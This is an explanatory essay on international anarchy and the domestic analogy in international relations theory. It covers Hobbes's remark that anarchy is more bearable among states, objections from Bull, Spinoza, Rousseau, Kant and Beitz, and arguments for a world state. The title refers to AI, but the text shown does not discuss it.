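# Order without government: international anarchy, the domestic analogy and what carries over to AI

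## What do anarchy and the domestic analogy mean in international thought?

International anarchy is the condition of states that have no government above them. Each state makes and enforces law at home, but no body has both the authority to make law for all states and the force to make them obey it. The United Nations is not such a body, since its members created it by treaty and it has no standing army. States still trade with one another, keep most of their treaties and exchange ambassadors, but they also fight wars, some of them enormous. Theories of international relations have to account for both the order and the wars. The order is more puzzling, because a long tradition of political thought holds that people without police and courts will rob and kill one another, or at least live in fear of it.

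### Anarchy, sovereignty and the state of nature

Anarchy here has its original Greek meaning, "without a ruler", and does not imply chaos. Friends who play football in a park without a referee play under anarchy, because nobody has the authority to award a free kick, yet the game usually goes on. Lawyers applied the word to states long before it became common in political science. The German jurist Georg Jellinek described both international law and the community of states as *anarchisch*, as Suganami (1985) notes in *Domestic analogy in proposals for world order, 1814-1945*, a doctoral thesis on plans for international peace. Hedley Bull, an Australian theorist who taught in Britain, later called his best-known book *The Anarchical Society* (1977).

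States live under anarchy because each is sovereign, both internally and externally. Internal sovereignty is final authority within a territory. A driver may contest a speeding fine in the country's courts, but cannot escape it by setting up a rival court. External sovereignty is independence from any authority outside the territory. A driver who crosses from Sweden into Norway must follow Norwegian speed limits, and the Swedish parliament has no authority over them. If every state has final authority at home, nobody can have final authority over all of them, so government within states and anarchy among them go together.

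The state of nature is the condition of people who live without a government. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, and other writers on the social contract used the idea to explain why people would agree to have a government. Two parties of hikers who reach the same small campsite, several days' walk from the nearest ranger, are briefly in something like a state of nature. If they disagree about who may sleep there, they can settle it only by persuasion, numbers or strength. Hobbes's remedy was a common power, an authority strong enough to keep everyone to the rules. When two drivers collide at a crossing, each might prefer to drive off, but they stay and exchange names and insurance details, partly because the police and the courts enforce the duty to stay.

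Since states have no common power above them, many writers say that they are in a state of nature too. Grewal (2016), a legal scholar, attributes this view to the realists, a school that formed in the mid-twentieth century around political scientists such as Hans Morgenthau and saw the international domain as anarchic and therefore dangerous. According to *IR and the state of nature* (Jahn, 1999), Martin Wight, a British theorist of the same period, put the identification of international politics with the state of nature "at the heart of international theory itself". For Wight, the lack of a common power also justified studying international relations as a discipline separate from political theory. *The State of Nature* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), a short essay for general readers, compares the present international scene to Hobbes's condition, in which the weak have no rights that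 the strong must respect. That comparison fits conquest and threats better than it fits trade and treaties.

### The domestic analogy

Anyone who thinks of states as individuals in a state of nature can easily conclude that states also need a common government. Bull gave the standard definition of this reasoning, known as the domestic analogy, in 1966. In the wording that Suganami quotes, it starts from the idea that individuals will keep the peace only if they "stand in awe of a common power", and concludes that the same is true of states. Bull added that, on this view, social order depends on the same conditions among states as within them, so the institutions of domestic society should be reproduced on a world scale. He set out the argument in order to oppose it, mainly because he thought states differ from persons in important ways.

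The term "domestic analogy" is at least three decades older than Bull's definition, though reference works often credit him with both. Suganami found it in "The Future of the Collective System", a lecture that C. A. W. Manning gave at the Geneva Institute of International Relations in 1935. Manning, who helped to found international relations as an academic subject in Britain, influenced Bull. Suganami calls the lecture only one of the early instances, so someone else may have used the term first. The practice is much older than the term. Bottici (2009) observes that debate on international relations has included analogies from domestic experience since its beginnings.

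Manning told his audience that such analogies allowed "only the most hesitant application", but he made an exception for one. He argued that a state depends on enough people being willing to approve of its arrangements or at least put up with them, and that a collective system among states would need a similar willingness. Suganami replies that this is not an analogy at all, and his reason helps define the term. He compares Manning's argument with one he adapts from the nineteenth-century jurist James Lorimer. In that argument, experience shows that individuals need a government with a legislature, courts and an executive to live together in good order; states are like individuals; so states need an international government with the same branches.

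A genuine domestic analogy, such as Lorimer's, depends on evidence from life inside states and on a likeness between states and people. Either premise could be false. Somebody might find an orderly society that has no government, or show that states are too unlike individuals for the inference to hold. Manning's premise is that a social system cannot work unless enough of the people who operate it are disposed to let it work. This is necessarily true, because "enough" means only as many as the system needs. It therefore applies to a system of states without any comparison between states and people.

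Not every plan for a world body relies on the domestic analogy. For Suganami, the clearest case of one that does is an international police force, where the planner infers that order among states requires police because order among individuals does. An international agency that coordinated economic policy to reduce unemployment in each member country would not rely on the analogy, because its purpose would be jobs for individual men and women. States can be said to live together in an orderly way, if only by metaphor, but a state cannot be out of work. The planner would be using the analogy again if they argued that peace among states requires a fair distribution of wealth among them, just as peace among citizens does within a country.

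### Two comparisons under one name

Bull's definition contains a further ambiguity. Rolf (2014), in *The state of nature analogy in international relations theory*, argues that the term "domestic analogy" often covers two different analogies. One compares international society with domestic society, which has a government, courts and police. The other compares states with individuals in the state of nature, who have none of these. Rolf would keep the name "domestic analogy" for the first and call the second the "state of nature analogy", because "domestic" and "state of nature" are opposites and it is odd to call an argument that starts from the state of nature "domestic".

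The two comparisons also lead to different kinds of conclusion. Comparing states with ungoverned individuals offers a diagnosis of what states have to fear from one another, while comparing international society with a well-run country offers a prescription. Many realists accept the diagnosis but refuse the prescription, describing world politics in Hobbes's terms without expecting a world government to result. Someone else might find the present relations of states quite tolerable and still want a court for their disputes. Bull's definition joins the two comparisons, since the "awe of a common power" belongs to Hobbes's account of how people escape the state of nature, while the institutions to be reproduced on a world scale come from societies that have already escaped it.

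Rolf had himself kept both comparisons under the one name a year earlier. In Rolf (2013), in *Order and Justice on an International Scale?*, he followed the usage of a literature that mostly treats "domestic" as the opposite of "international". The same work breaks Hobbes's argument about individuals into steps, which makes it easier to see where a writer on states gets off:

1. Individuals in the state of nature live under anarchy.
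2. Because they do, they are in a state of war. In Hobbes this means a standing readiness to fight with no assurance of peace, whether or not anyone is fighting.
3. This state of war is intolerable.
4. Because it is intolerable, they submit to a common power.

Rolf then asks how many of these steps hold for states. If states did not live under anarchy, the analogy would be void. If they live under anarchy and in a state of war they can tolerate, the analogy is partial and does not show that they need a common power. If their state of war is intolerable, the analogy is complete, and states have the same reason to submit to an authority that individuals had.

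Most theorists grant that states live under anarchy, so much of the later dispute is about the third step. Those who doubt that step can cite Hobbes himself, who remarked that sovereigns stay armed and watch one another, but that this does not bring the misery that anarchy brings to individuals.

### The League of Nations

The comparison with domestic society had its largest practical effect after the First World War. Suganami explains that a planner who accepts it can aim either for a world state or for the transfer of certain domestic principles to states that remain sovereign. The League of Nations was an attempt at the second, more modest option. *The effect of the failure of the League on attitudes* (Suganami, 2009) describes the League, which came into existence in January 1920, as an association of sovereign states that were to cooperate and to achieve peace and security. Its planners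 knew from their own countries how courts and police worked, and according to Suganami's thesis, the League was shaped by the assumption that international society should become more like domestic society in its structure.

Before 1914 many international lawyers wanted an international court but saw no pressing need for an international police force. Lassa Oppenheim, the author of a leading English textbook of international law, had called for a permanent court and believed that its verdicts would need no enforcement. In February 1919 he wrote to Theodore Marburg, an organiser of the American League to Enforce Peace, that "the war has changed everything". If a state lost its case and went to war anyway, the proposed League would now have to side with the state under attack. Suganami finds an equally abrupt turn in Franz von Liszt, who had maintained through ten editions of his German textbook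 that coercion had no place in international law. In the eleventh edition, of 1918, Liszt judged international law by the standard of domestic law and described it as still at a primitive stage, which domestic law had left behind long ago, because it lacked organised sanctions.

The League's founders provided some version of both institutions. A Permanent Court of International Justice was to decide disputes between states, and the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, obliged members to break off trade with any member that went to war in breach of its treaty promises. Each fell well short of its domestic model. A person sued by a neighbour cannot decline the court's jurisdiction, but the Permanent Court had no compulsory jurisdiction over states, which Oppenheim listed among the League's defects. He also objected that a member could withdraw or be expelled, because he thought the League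 should use force to make a defiant member accept its decisions. Even so, he did not ask for an international government with its own parliament, army and navy, and thought no state would consent to one.

The project was also somewhat circular. The League rested on a treaty, and, as Suganami points out, a treaty can found an organisation only if states already consider themselves bound by their agreements. So at least part of the order the League was supposed to supply had to exist before the League did.

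The League's members did not stop Italy's conquest of Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in 1935 and 1936, and the Second World War followed in 1939. The domestic analogy was discredited along with the League. Suganami writes that specialists came to associate it with everything that had been wrong in international thought before the historian E. H. Carr published his critique of the League's approach. Suganami also suspects that professional interest played a part. If ideas about domestic politics were enough to explain world politics, international relations would have a weaker claim to be a separate subject, and he doubts it is pure coincidence that Manning, who spent much of his life establishing the subject, criticized the analogy.

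The League's failure, though, is ambiguous evidence against the domestic analogy. By Oppenheim's standards, the founders had copied too little, because the court could not summon the parties and a state could give up its membership. Bull drew the opposite lesson, that the copying itself did harm because the new legal limits on force interfered with older practices by which states had kept order. The League's record cannot show which of them was right, because nobody has yet tried copying domestic institutions in full.

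### Four answers to the puzzle

States kept a degree of order before the League and have kept a degree of order since, and four schools of theory explain this in different ways. The English School, to which Manning, Wight and Bull belong, argues that states form a society of their own, with common interests and rules and settled practices such as diplomacy. Structural realists, whose leading author is the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, attribute what order there is to the distribution of power among states that each look after their own survival. Cooperation theorists, who borrow from economics and game theory, argue that self-interested states will keep an agreement when they expect to deal with one another again and would lose more later than they could gain by cheating now. Constructivists, who in this field owe most to Alexander Wendt, argue that anarchy has no fixed result,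 and that states live in fear or in peace depending on whether they have come to see one another as enemies, rivals or friends.

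## Why did Hobbes find anarchy among states more bearable than among individuals?

Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that anarchy is less miserable among states than among individuals because people can go on working while their rulers threaten one another. He gave only this reason, in half a sentence, and never developed it, so later readers have supplied more, some of which fit his writings better than others. The remark comes near the end of chapter 13, where Hobbes argues that people without a common power live in a state of war, and it is easiest to understand alongside his account of what such a war destroys.

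### The argument of chapter 13

Hobbes begins by claiming that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in mind than in body, because prudence comes from experience, and people gain equal experience in equal time. He adds, half-jokingly, that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign of an equal distribution.

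People with equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want. If two of them want something that only one can have, neither has much reason to give way, and they become enemies. Hobbes's example is someone who plants or builds on a good piece of land. Others will probably join forces to take the crop, and perhaps the farmer's life or liberty too. Once they have moved in, they face the same danger from the next group.

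People in this position feel what Hobbes calls "diffidence", by which he means distrust. He thinks their most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means striking first and mastering as many others as they can, by force or trickery, until nobody is strong enough to endanger them. Even people with modest wants have to behave like this, because a few others enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. A farmer who only defended her own field would not hold out against them for long.

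Hobbes finds three main causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (distrust) makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation, sometimes over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

The resulting war need not involve much fighting. Hobbes compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Two neighbours who have never fought are at war in this sense if each keeps a weapon by the door and neither can rely on the other. Uncertainty alone causes much of the harm. Hobbes's list of what people lose begins with industry, by which he means productive work in general, since nobody will work hard for a result that someone else may take. People also lose farming, shipping and building, then arts, letters and society, and life becomes "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

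### The posture of gladiators

Hobbes expected readers to object that nobody had ever lived in a state of nature. He conceded that it had never existed across the whole world, but he gave three examples. He claimed that many peoples in America had no government beyond small families, and he thought civil war showed how people live once they lose their government. His third example was kings. Because sovereigns are independent, he wrote, they are always "in the state and posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. The weapons are the forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers, and the eyes are the spies they keep in neighbouring countries.

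This example created a difficulty for Hobbes. The subjects of these kings farmed, built and traded by sea, though he held that nobody does these things in a state of war. He answers at the end of the passage that because sovereigns "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", their hostility does not bring the misery "which accompanies the liberty of particular men". By this liberty he means the freedom of private individuals who have no ruler.

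Hobbes is comparing how well people live under the two kinds of anarchy, not predicting that states will keep the peace. By his definition, sovereigns with guns on the frontier are already at war. His only reason for the difference is economic. A sovereign keeps order behind the frontier, so a farmer can expect to harvest what she sows, without the uncertainty that made work pointless in the state of nature. The word "thereby" suggests that the armed posture itself helps, presumably because the forts that alarm the neighbours also keep them out.

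Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, calls the remark an important qualification of Hobbes's comparison between states and individuals. In his reading, the same sovereign powers that make social life possible within states create anarchy among them. He illustrates this with total disarmament. If all states agreed to scrap their armies, each would still want enough armed men to keep order at home, and those men would worry its neighbours. Few people would give up all internal security forces to remove that worry.

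Of the steps Rolf distinguishes, Hobbes accepts that states live under anarchy and in a state of war, but not that this state of war is intolerable. He therefore has no need to recommend a world government, and he never does. Bull finds another possible reason for this in Hobbes's premise that individuals set up a commonwealth partly to defend themselves against outsiders, since mankind as a whole has no outsiders to fear.

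### Can a state die?

Bull also suggests a reason that Hobbes did not give, which is that states are harder to destroy than people. He takes this idea from Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, and Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Spinoza observed that a person has to sleep every day and often falls ill, while a commonwealth can arrange a defence that does not depend on any one member. Clausewitz held that war never consists of a single blow and that a defeated state may recover. If they are right, a sovereign can risk waiting in situations where an individual would have to strike first.

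This is a good argument, at least for the time before nuclear weapons, but it is hard to find in Hobbes, who tended to stress that states are mortal. Jaede (2015) points out in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought* that Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that sovereignty is subject to "violent death by foreign war", and that he had made a similar comparison eleven years earlier in *The Elements of Law*.

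Jaede thinks what happens to the subjects when a state dies is more important. According to Hobbes, once an enemy has won a final victory and the state's forces can no longer keep fighting, the commonwealth dissolves and its members may protect themselves as they see fit. They may submit to the victor, who has a motive to spare them because he needs their trust and obedience to rule them. Hobbes thought a conqueror should treat his new subjects like those who had agreed to the original social contract, and he praised the Romans for giving some conquered peoples the privileges and even the name of Romans. A farmer can therefore survive the violent death of her state and pay taxes to a different king, whereas she cannot survive her own violent death.

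This explanation has much better support in the text, since Hobbes discusses submission to a conqueror in all his main political works. But he does not connect it with the remark about industry, and it helps to answer a slightly different question, which is why defeat need not be a catastrophe for ordinary people. The remark about industry concerns their lives while the sovereigns are still watching one another. Some people also fare worse in defeat than others. Hobbes observed that an enemy usually aims at the head of a state, so the sovereign may die while the subjects survive, though sometimes subjects die too. In *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, he recorded that Oliver Cromwell subdued Ireland with "horrid executions" and killed or exterminated a great part of its people.

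Bull adds that a follower of Hobbes would apparently have to submit to a new Alexander the Great who had conquered most of the world, if the remaining governments could no longer protect anyone. So although Hobbes gives states no reason to create a world government by agreement, he gives individuals no good reason to resist one imposed by conquest.

### Equality among states

States may also hold back because they are too evenly matched for an attack to look promising. The main evidence for this view is in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes says that the number of people who must join together to be secure depends on the enemy they fear. A group is large enough when the enemy's advantage is not "of so visible and conspicuous moment" that it would decide a war and so tempt him to start one.

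Small groups fail this test because, as Hobbes explains in the same chapter, a few extra fighters are enough for one side to win. One extra fighter makes a side of four a quarter larger, while a thousand extra make a side of 40,000 only 2.5 per cent larger, which is too little for anyone to be confident of the result. A large group also needs unity, because people who each follow their own judgement get in one another's way, and a few who agree can easily subdue them. Hobbes therefore thinks a large population needs a sovereign before its numbers can protect it.

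Jaede concludes that states with similar numbers of obedient subjects have what he calls an artificial equality, artificial because it exists only where people have set up states. He claims it has the opposite effect to the natural equality of individuals. In the state of nature, equality gives everyone hope of success, which leads people to distrust one another and strike first. Among states, rough equality leaves neither side with an obvious advantage, so a sovereign takes a large risk by attacking. Hobbes thought sovereigns should take such risks seriously, and in *De Cive* (1642) he compared war for profit to gambling, which leaves most people poorer.

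Equality causes war among Hobbes's individuals but prevents it among Jaede's states because it is a slightly different kind of equality in each case. Hobbes's individuals are equal in their ability to kill, and since anyone can kill anyone else by surprise, each has a reason to strike first. Jaede's states are equal in their ability to fight a war, which both attacker and defender can use. Jaede's explanation therefore depends on something like Bull's. If one surprise attack could destroy a kingdom and its means of defence, its sovereign would have the same reasons as an individual to strike first, however well matched the two sides were.

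Jaede presents this as a reconstruction and says he knows of no earlier reader who had considered it. Chapter 17 supports him only in part. Hobbes is discussing how large a commonwealth has to be, and a state far stronger than all its neighbours passes his test easily. Rough equality becomes necessary only if every state is to pass at once, which Hobbes does not discuss. A few lines earlier, he writes that cities and kingdoms enlarge their territory on any pretence of danger and try to subdue or weaken their neighbours. He thinks they do so justly, because they have no other security. If so, sovereigns are constantly trying to escape the equality that is supposed to protect them.

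Hobbes returned to the subject in a dialogue on the common laws of England, which *Hobbes and the Foundations of Modern International Thought* (Armitage, 2006) dates to 1666. One speaker, a lawyer, warns against expecting a secure peace between two nations, because there is no power over both to punish the one that does wrong. Mutual fear may restrain them for a while, but he expects them to attack "upon every visible advantage". He adds that the most visible advantage arises when one nation obeys its king and the other does not.

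Jaede takes this as confirmation that states can coexist as long as each is well ordered and strong enough to deter the others. Armitage takes the same words to mean that there could be no hope of peace among commonwealths. Jaede is right that the lawyer allows for quiet periods, but the passage also shows how easily they can end. Artificial equality depends on obedience, so a rebellion can destroy it even if the country's population doesn't shrink. Hobbes's readers had seen rebellion divide their own country in the 1640s.

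The remark about industry does not depend on any of this. Deterrence would protect industry by making wars rarer, but people can also work behind a frontier because their army is winning or the neighbouring king is busy elsewhere.

### Was Hobbes a realist?

Textbooks on international relations often present Hobbes as a founder of realism. Bull also places him, with Machiavelli and Hegel, at the source of that tradition, and reads him as denying that states form any kind of society. But Bull also calls Hobbes's approach "deeply pacific". Hobbes did not glorify war, and his laws of nature, the rules that anyone who wants to survive can work out by reason, require sovereigns to seek peace, keep their agreements, protect envoys and accept arbitration. Sovereigns are obliged to act on these rules only when it is safe to do so.

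Noel Malcolm, a historian who has written widely on Hobbes, is much more hostile to the textbooks in *What Hobbes Really Said*. He thinks they have invented a crude ultra-realist in order to refute him. Hans Morgenthau, for instance, took Hobbes to mean that there is no morality outside the state. Malcolm replies that Hobbes believed the laws of nature applied between states, and that Hobbes called the law of nations and the law of nature "the same thing". Malcolm's examples are the rules that mediators of peace should have safe conduct and that people should allow one another to trade. The trade rule is weaker evidence, because Armitage found that Hobbes included it in *The Elements of Law* but dropped it without explanation from *De Cive* and *Leviathan*. Hobbes kept the rule on safe conduct in all three.

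Malcolm's case is stronger on wars of conquest. Hobbes mocked monarchs who fought for the sake of fighting, and he listed an "insatiable appetite, or bulimia, of enlarging dominion" among the diseases of a state. He also thought that leagues between states were lawful, and profitable for as long as they lasted. Yet Malcolm does not present Hobbes as a liberal. For Hobbes, the duty to seek peace rests on self-interest, and a sovereign may set it aside when survival requires it.

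Armitage instead asks how Hobbes came to have this reputation. Lawyers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, such as Samuel Pufendorf, valued him for treating the law of nations as the law of nature applied to states. His picture of states in a state of nature attracted much less comment, although Leibniz approved of his comparison of states to gladiators. Political scientists and lawyers first came to see international relations as anarchic for their own reasons, and then cited Hobbes, some to support the idea and others to discredit it. Armitage concludes that if a "Hobbesian" theory means competition without any possibility of cooperation, then Hobbes "was no Hobbesian". This history shows that the realist reading is recent, but not that it is wrong, since earlier readers may have had other interests.

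Hanson (1984), in *Thomas Hobbes's "highway to peace"*, argued that Hobbes seems to have meant some of his proposals on politics and education to improve relations between states as well as life within them. Monthathip (2025), in *International anarchy?*, argues that Hobbes developed the state of nature in response to religious civil war, a dispute among Protestants about free will, and English colonisation in America, and that realists have read modern concerns into it. These origins would explain why Hobbes wrote so little about relations between states, but he did apply the idea to states himself in the passage about gladiators.

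Much of this disagreement depends on what realism means. Hobbes believed that sovereigns must arm themselves, distrust their neighbours and ultimately rely on their own strength, but not that morality applies only within states or that power is worth having for its own sake. He also thought that anarchy makes life less bad among states than among ungoverned individuals, though readers who know him only from quotations can easily miss this. Monthathip reproduces the lines that realists often cite as evidence that Hobbes was one of them, and the quotation ends at "a posture of war", just before the remark about industry.

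## Where does the comparison of states with individuals break down?

Hobbes compared states with individuals in the state of nature, and then noted that the subjects of hostile sovereigns can still work in safety. Later writers have found many other differences, and several of them conclude that the comparison does not show that states need a government. Written out as an argument, the domestic analogy has three premises and a conclusion:

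1. Individuals can live together in peace only under a common power.
2. States live in the condition that Hobbes described as the state of nature.
3. States resemble individuals in whatever makes a common power necessary.
4. States can therefore live in peace only under a common power.

Someone who gives a limping dog ibuprofen reasons in much the same way. Ibuprofen relieves pain in people, the dog is in pain, and the owner assumes dogs resemble people in the ways that matter. The drug can poison the dog even if the owner is right about its effect on people and about the dog's pain.

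### Bull's three objections

In the second chapter of *The Anarchical Society*, Bull challenged all three premises. He first disputed the claim that states live in Hobbes's state of nature, where people have no industry or trade, recognise no rules of right and wrong, and are in a state of war. Bull thought only the last of these is true of states. A Danish company can sell butter in Japan without a world government. Governments that go to war usually try to show that the war is lawful, which would be pointless if nobody recognised any rules. But even in peacetime, they keep armies ready to fight one another.

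Bull conceded a little more in his later essay on Hobbes, writing that the logic Hobbes described still underlies relations among states, although it is fully visible only in a crisis. A defender of the analogy could reply that a state of war is enough by itself to justify a common power. The reply has some force, but Hobbes's individuals wanted to escape poverty as well as danger, and on Bull's account anarchy among states does not cause that poverty.

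Bull also doubted that individuals keep the peace only because they fear a ruler. He argued that even in a modern state, mutual interest, a sense of community and habit also help keep the peace. A shopkeeper gives the right change because she wants the customer to come back, and because she has always done so. In the essay on Hobbes, Bull reports that one tradition of thought compares states with individuals in the state of nature described by John Locke, an English philosopher a generation after Hobbes. Those individuals form a society without a government, but they have to interpret and enforce its rules themselves, so justice is crude and uncertain. Bull used anthropologists' descriptions of real societies without a government as further evidence.

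This objection casts doubt on the premise about individuals but doesn't quite refute it. The shopkeeper's honest habits may survive only because the police deal with the few people who would rob her. Hobbes argued that a few people who enjoy conquest are enough to make everyone else arm.

Bull's remaining objection is that states are unlike individuals, so anarchy could be tolerable for states even if individuals need a ruler. States are harder to kill, as he had learned from Spinoza and Clausewitz, and they are also more self-sufficient and much less equal. Hobbes's argument starts from the fact that the weakest person can kill the strongest, but Luxembourg cannot destroy France. Bull observes that great powers have been less vulnerable than small ones, and that in some periods islands have been less vulnerable than continental states. Between the world wars, Canada was known as a "fireproof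 house", while Belgium and Holland were in the front line. He regards this inequality as a basic condition of the order states have developed.

Jaede suggests that rough equality keeps Hobbes's states from attacking one another, but inequality may also discourage attacks. Two great powers may deter each other because they are evenly matched, while small states avoid challenging either of them because they are weaker. Inequality does little to protect the small states, though. Germany invaded Belgium in both world wars, so Belgians had less reason than Canadians to find anarchy tolerable.

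### Sleep, appetite and size

Bull was reviving an old idea. Suganami's *Reflections on the domestic analogy* (1986), an article on Bull and two of his contemporaries, cites passages in Spinoza, Samuel Pufendorf and Emer de Vattel on how states compare with persons.

Spinoza wrote, in a treatise on politics left unfinished at his death in 1677, that two commonwealths stand towards each other as two men do in the state of nature, except that a commonwealth can guard itself against being overpowered because, unlike a man, it does not have to sleep. This difference makes a state better able to defend itself, but it does not make its neighbours less hostile. Spinoza held that commonwealths are enemies by nature, that one alone can start a war while peace needs the consent of both, and that a treaty lasts only as long as the hope or fear that led them to sign it. He added that the more commonwealths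 join in a treaty of peace, the less each of them is to be feared.

Pufendorf, a German jurist who was teaching at Lund in Sweden in the same decade, agreed that states live in a state of nature but thought that they escape most of its inconveniences, because each can rely on the combined strength of its subjects. Vattel, a Swiss diplomat, went further in the preface to *The Law of Nations* (1758). The German philosopher Christian Wolff had imagined all nations as citizens of one great republic, and Vattel replied that nations need such a republic much less than individuals need a state. He reasoned that a person can do so little alone that he can hardly live without the help and laws of a society, but a nation can supply most of its own needs.

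This was reasonable to believe in 1758, when most Europeans ate food grown near their homes. Rolf doubts that it is still true, because entire countries now specialise in manufacturing, trade or finance. A country that no longer grows most of its own food depends on others much as a baker depends on a shoemaker.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau also thought that states differ from individuals, but he concluded that states are worse placed. In an unfinished essay on war from the 1750s, he pointed out that nature limits a person's size, strength and appetite, however rich the person is. A state is an artificial body with no fixed limit on its size. He therefore thought that inequality among states can grow until one has absorbed the rest, whereas inequality among people has natural limits. A state can also judge whether it is strong enough only by comparing itself with its neighbours, and it feels weak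 as long as one of them is stronger. A farmer with enough grain for the winter can stop worrying about her neighbour's harvest, but a king becomes relatively weaker when his neighbour annexes a province, even if he loses no land himself.

Spinoza and Rousseau can both be right, because a state may be better able than a person to survive an attack, as Spinoza argues, and still be harder to satisfy and so have more reason to threaten others, as Rousseau argues. Rousseau's worst case has not happened, although Austria, Prussia and Russia had divided all of Poland among themselves by 1795. Bull's argument from inequality needs an answer to Rousseau, since a gap between strong and weak states can steady their relations only if the strong eventually stop growing.

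### Kant's league

Immanuel Kant saw states much as Hobbes did, and at first he wanted to put them under a common power. In a 1793 essay he called for an international order "based upon enforceable public laws to which each state must submit", a position that E-International Relations, an academic website, identifies with the domestic analogy. Two years later, in *Perpetual Peace*, he instead proposed a league of free states with no power to coerce its members.

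Kant still did not trust unenforced law. Bull notes that Kant dismissed Pufendorf, Vattel and the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius as "miserable comforters". He complained that governments quoted these writers to justify their wars, and that none had ever called off a war because of them.

Kant gave several reasons for proposing a league of states rather than a world state, and one depends on a difference between states and individuals. He thought individuals in the state of nature may force one another to live under common laws, because they don't yet have any. A state already has laws at home, so in his view outsiders have no similar right to force it under theirs. He also argued that a state made up of all peoples would turn them into a single people, leaving no separate nations for a law of nations to govern.

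Kant's other reasons were practical. Existing states did not want a world republic, so a league was the best substitute they would accept. He also believed that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a world monarchy would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. This last reason applies to any very large government, whether states or individuals set it up.

Bull thinks that Kant also avoids a classic difficulty in Hobbes. If promises mean little without someone to enforce them, it is hard to see how people in the state of nature could make the promises that create an enforcer. Kant accepted that the states of his time could not cooperate effectively, but he expected them to become republics, which he thought could. Hobbes had no such hope, because he did not think that one kind of government behaves better abroad than another.

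### Beitz and duties across borders

The American political philosopher Charles Beitz attacked the comparison for a different purpose in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), which Grewal cites as a criticism of the realists' "Hobbesian" picture. Beitz wanted to refute the view that states have no moral duties to one another. Its defenders argued that nobody can be obliged to follow a rule when others are free to break it, and that states are always in this position because they live in a state of nature. Beitz replied that international relations would resemble Hobbes's state of nature only if four conditions held:

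- States are the only actors.
- They have roughly equal power, so that the weakest can defeat the strongest.
- Each can run its domestic affairs independently of what the others do at home.
- None can rely on the others to keep rules of cooperation unless a superior power enforces them.

He thought all four fail. Companies, alliances and international organisations act alongside states and give them common interests. The weakest states cannot seriously threaten the strongest. A rise in American interest rates can put people out of work in Brazil, so governments cannot manage their economies alone. States also routinely follow rules on trade, post and air traffic because they expect other states to follow them too.

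The condition about actors is the weakest part of Beitz's case. He contrasts world politics, which is full of coalitions, with a state of nature where individuals have no such associations. But Hobbes allowed for alliances and families. Levin and MacKay (2018), in *Domestic entanglements*, argue that the family in *Leviathan* is already a small political community, so Hobbes's state of nature contains ranks and rulers as well as anarchy. Coalitions alone therefore don't show that states have left the state of nature.

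Bull and Beitz both reject the comparison, but their reasons partly conflict. Bull argues that states can do without a government because they are more self-sufficient than individuals, while Beitz argues that states depend on one another so much that they no longer resemble the isolated individuals of the state of nature. If Beitz is right, Bull loses one of his reasons for thinking states can do without a government.

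Bull and Beitz also wanted different things from the argument. As Levin and MacKay quote him, Bull hoped to "establish the autonomy of international relations", and he went on to study rules and practices that belong to states. Beitz concluded that moral duties cross borders. John Rawls, another American philosopher, had proposed that a single society should permit inequalities only if they benefit its worst-off group. Beitz argued that this group should include the poor of every country, since people in different countries already produce and trade together. A Swiss taxpayer might then owe something to a farmer in Mali as a matter of justice, just as she owes something to the unemployed in Zurich.

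In 1983 Beitz gave up the claim that such duties depend on trade. He now thought that people everywhere have the same basic moral capacities, and that this is enough for principles of justice to cover them all. His conclusion about justice no longer relied on facts about interdependence, although his criticism of the Hobbesian picture still did.

### Some institutions travel better than others

Bull called the use of analogies "a sign of infancy in a subject". Suganami quotes the remark in *Reflections on the domestic analogy* and replies, there and in a 1989 book, that rejecting the domestic analogy wholesale is as careless as accepting it wholesale. Domestic society includes courts, police, taxes and contracts, and some of these might work among states even if others would not.

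Suganami found the same confusion among supporters and opponents of the domestic analogy. Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer of the mid-twentieth century, insisted that international law must meet the standards of domestic law to count as law. Otfried Nippold, who wrote in German before the First World War, preferred arbitration to a court for states because he believed that judgment by a court was contrary to the nature of international law. Suganami argued that both men confused two logically distinct questions: what counts as law, and which institutions work best for states. For example, a definition of law doesn't establish whether a court would settle a fishing dispute better than an arbitrator would.

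Suganami's approach makes the question more practical. A rule that agreements are binding carries over easily to states, because two states can follow it even if no one is stronger than both. A police force is harder to copy. Police officers can arrest a burglar without fighting his neighbours, but an international force that tried to arrest the president of a great power would start a war.

States have set up a common authority at least once. In the early 1950s France, West Germany and four other countries created the European Coal and Steel Community, whose High Authority could make binding decisions about their coal and steel industries. Rolf argues that the governments had much the same rationale as the individuals who set up a common authority in *Leviathan*. He does not expect the world to follow, because he thinks it differs too much from Europe. The High Authority had no army, so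 it shows that states can hand over part of their authority, but not that they would submit to Hobbes's sovereign.

Even writers who reject one domestic comparison tend to use another. Beitz denied that states live in Hobbes's state of nature, but he borrowed his principle of justice from a theory of domestic society. Suganami disagreed with a reviewer who had called Beitz much more cautious about such parallels than the British theorist Andrew Linklater.

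### A world state on Hobbes's own premises

The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra revived the case for a world state in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022). He admits the argument is no longer Hobbes's own, but thinks it follows from what Hobbes believed about human beings.

One attempt to repair the comparison between states and individuals starts from Sætra's view that Hobbes exaggerated the misery of the state of nature in *Leviathan* for rhetorical effect. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes had written more mildly that people without government lacked "the ornaments and comforts of life". If they had families and alliances, they presumably had some industry too, which would make their anarchy more like that of states. But if life in the state of nature is fairly tolerable, there is less reason to want a government, and neither individuals nor states have to accept an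 absolute ruler to escape it.

Sætra's other version is stronger because it does not compare states with individuals. Hobbes valued a state only for the protection it gives its people, and he took for granted that the world had many states. Sætra regards their borders as arbitrary. He would choose a world government over separate states if it brought individuals more peace. This argument does not depend on whether a state can sleep or feed itself, so most of Bull's third objection does not apply to it.

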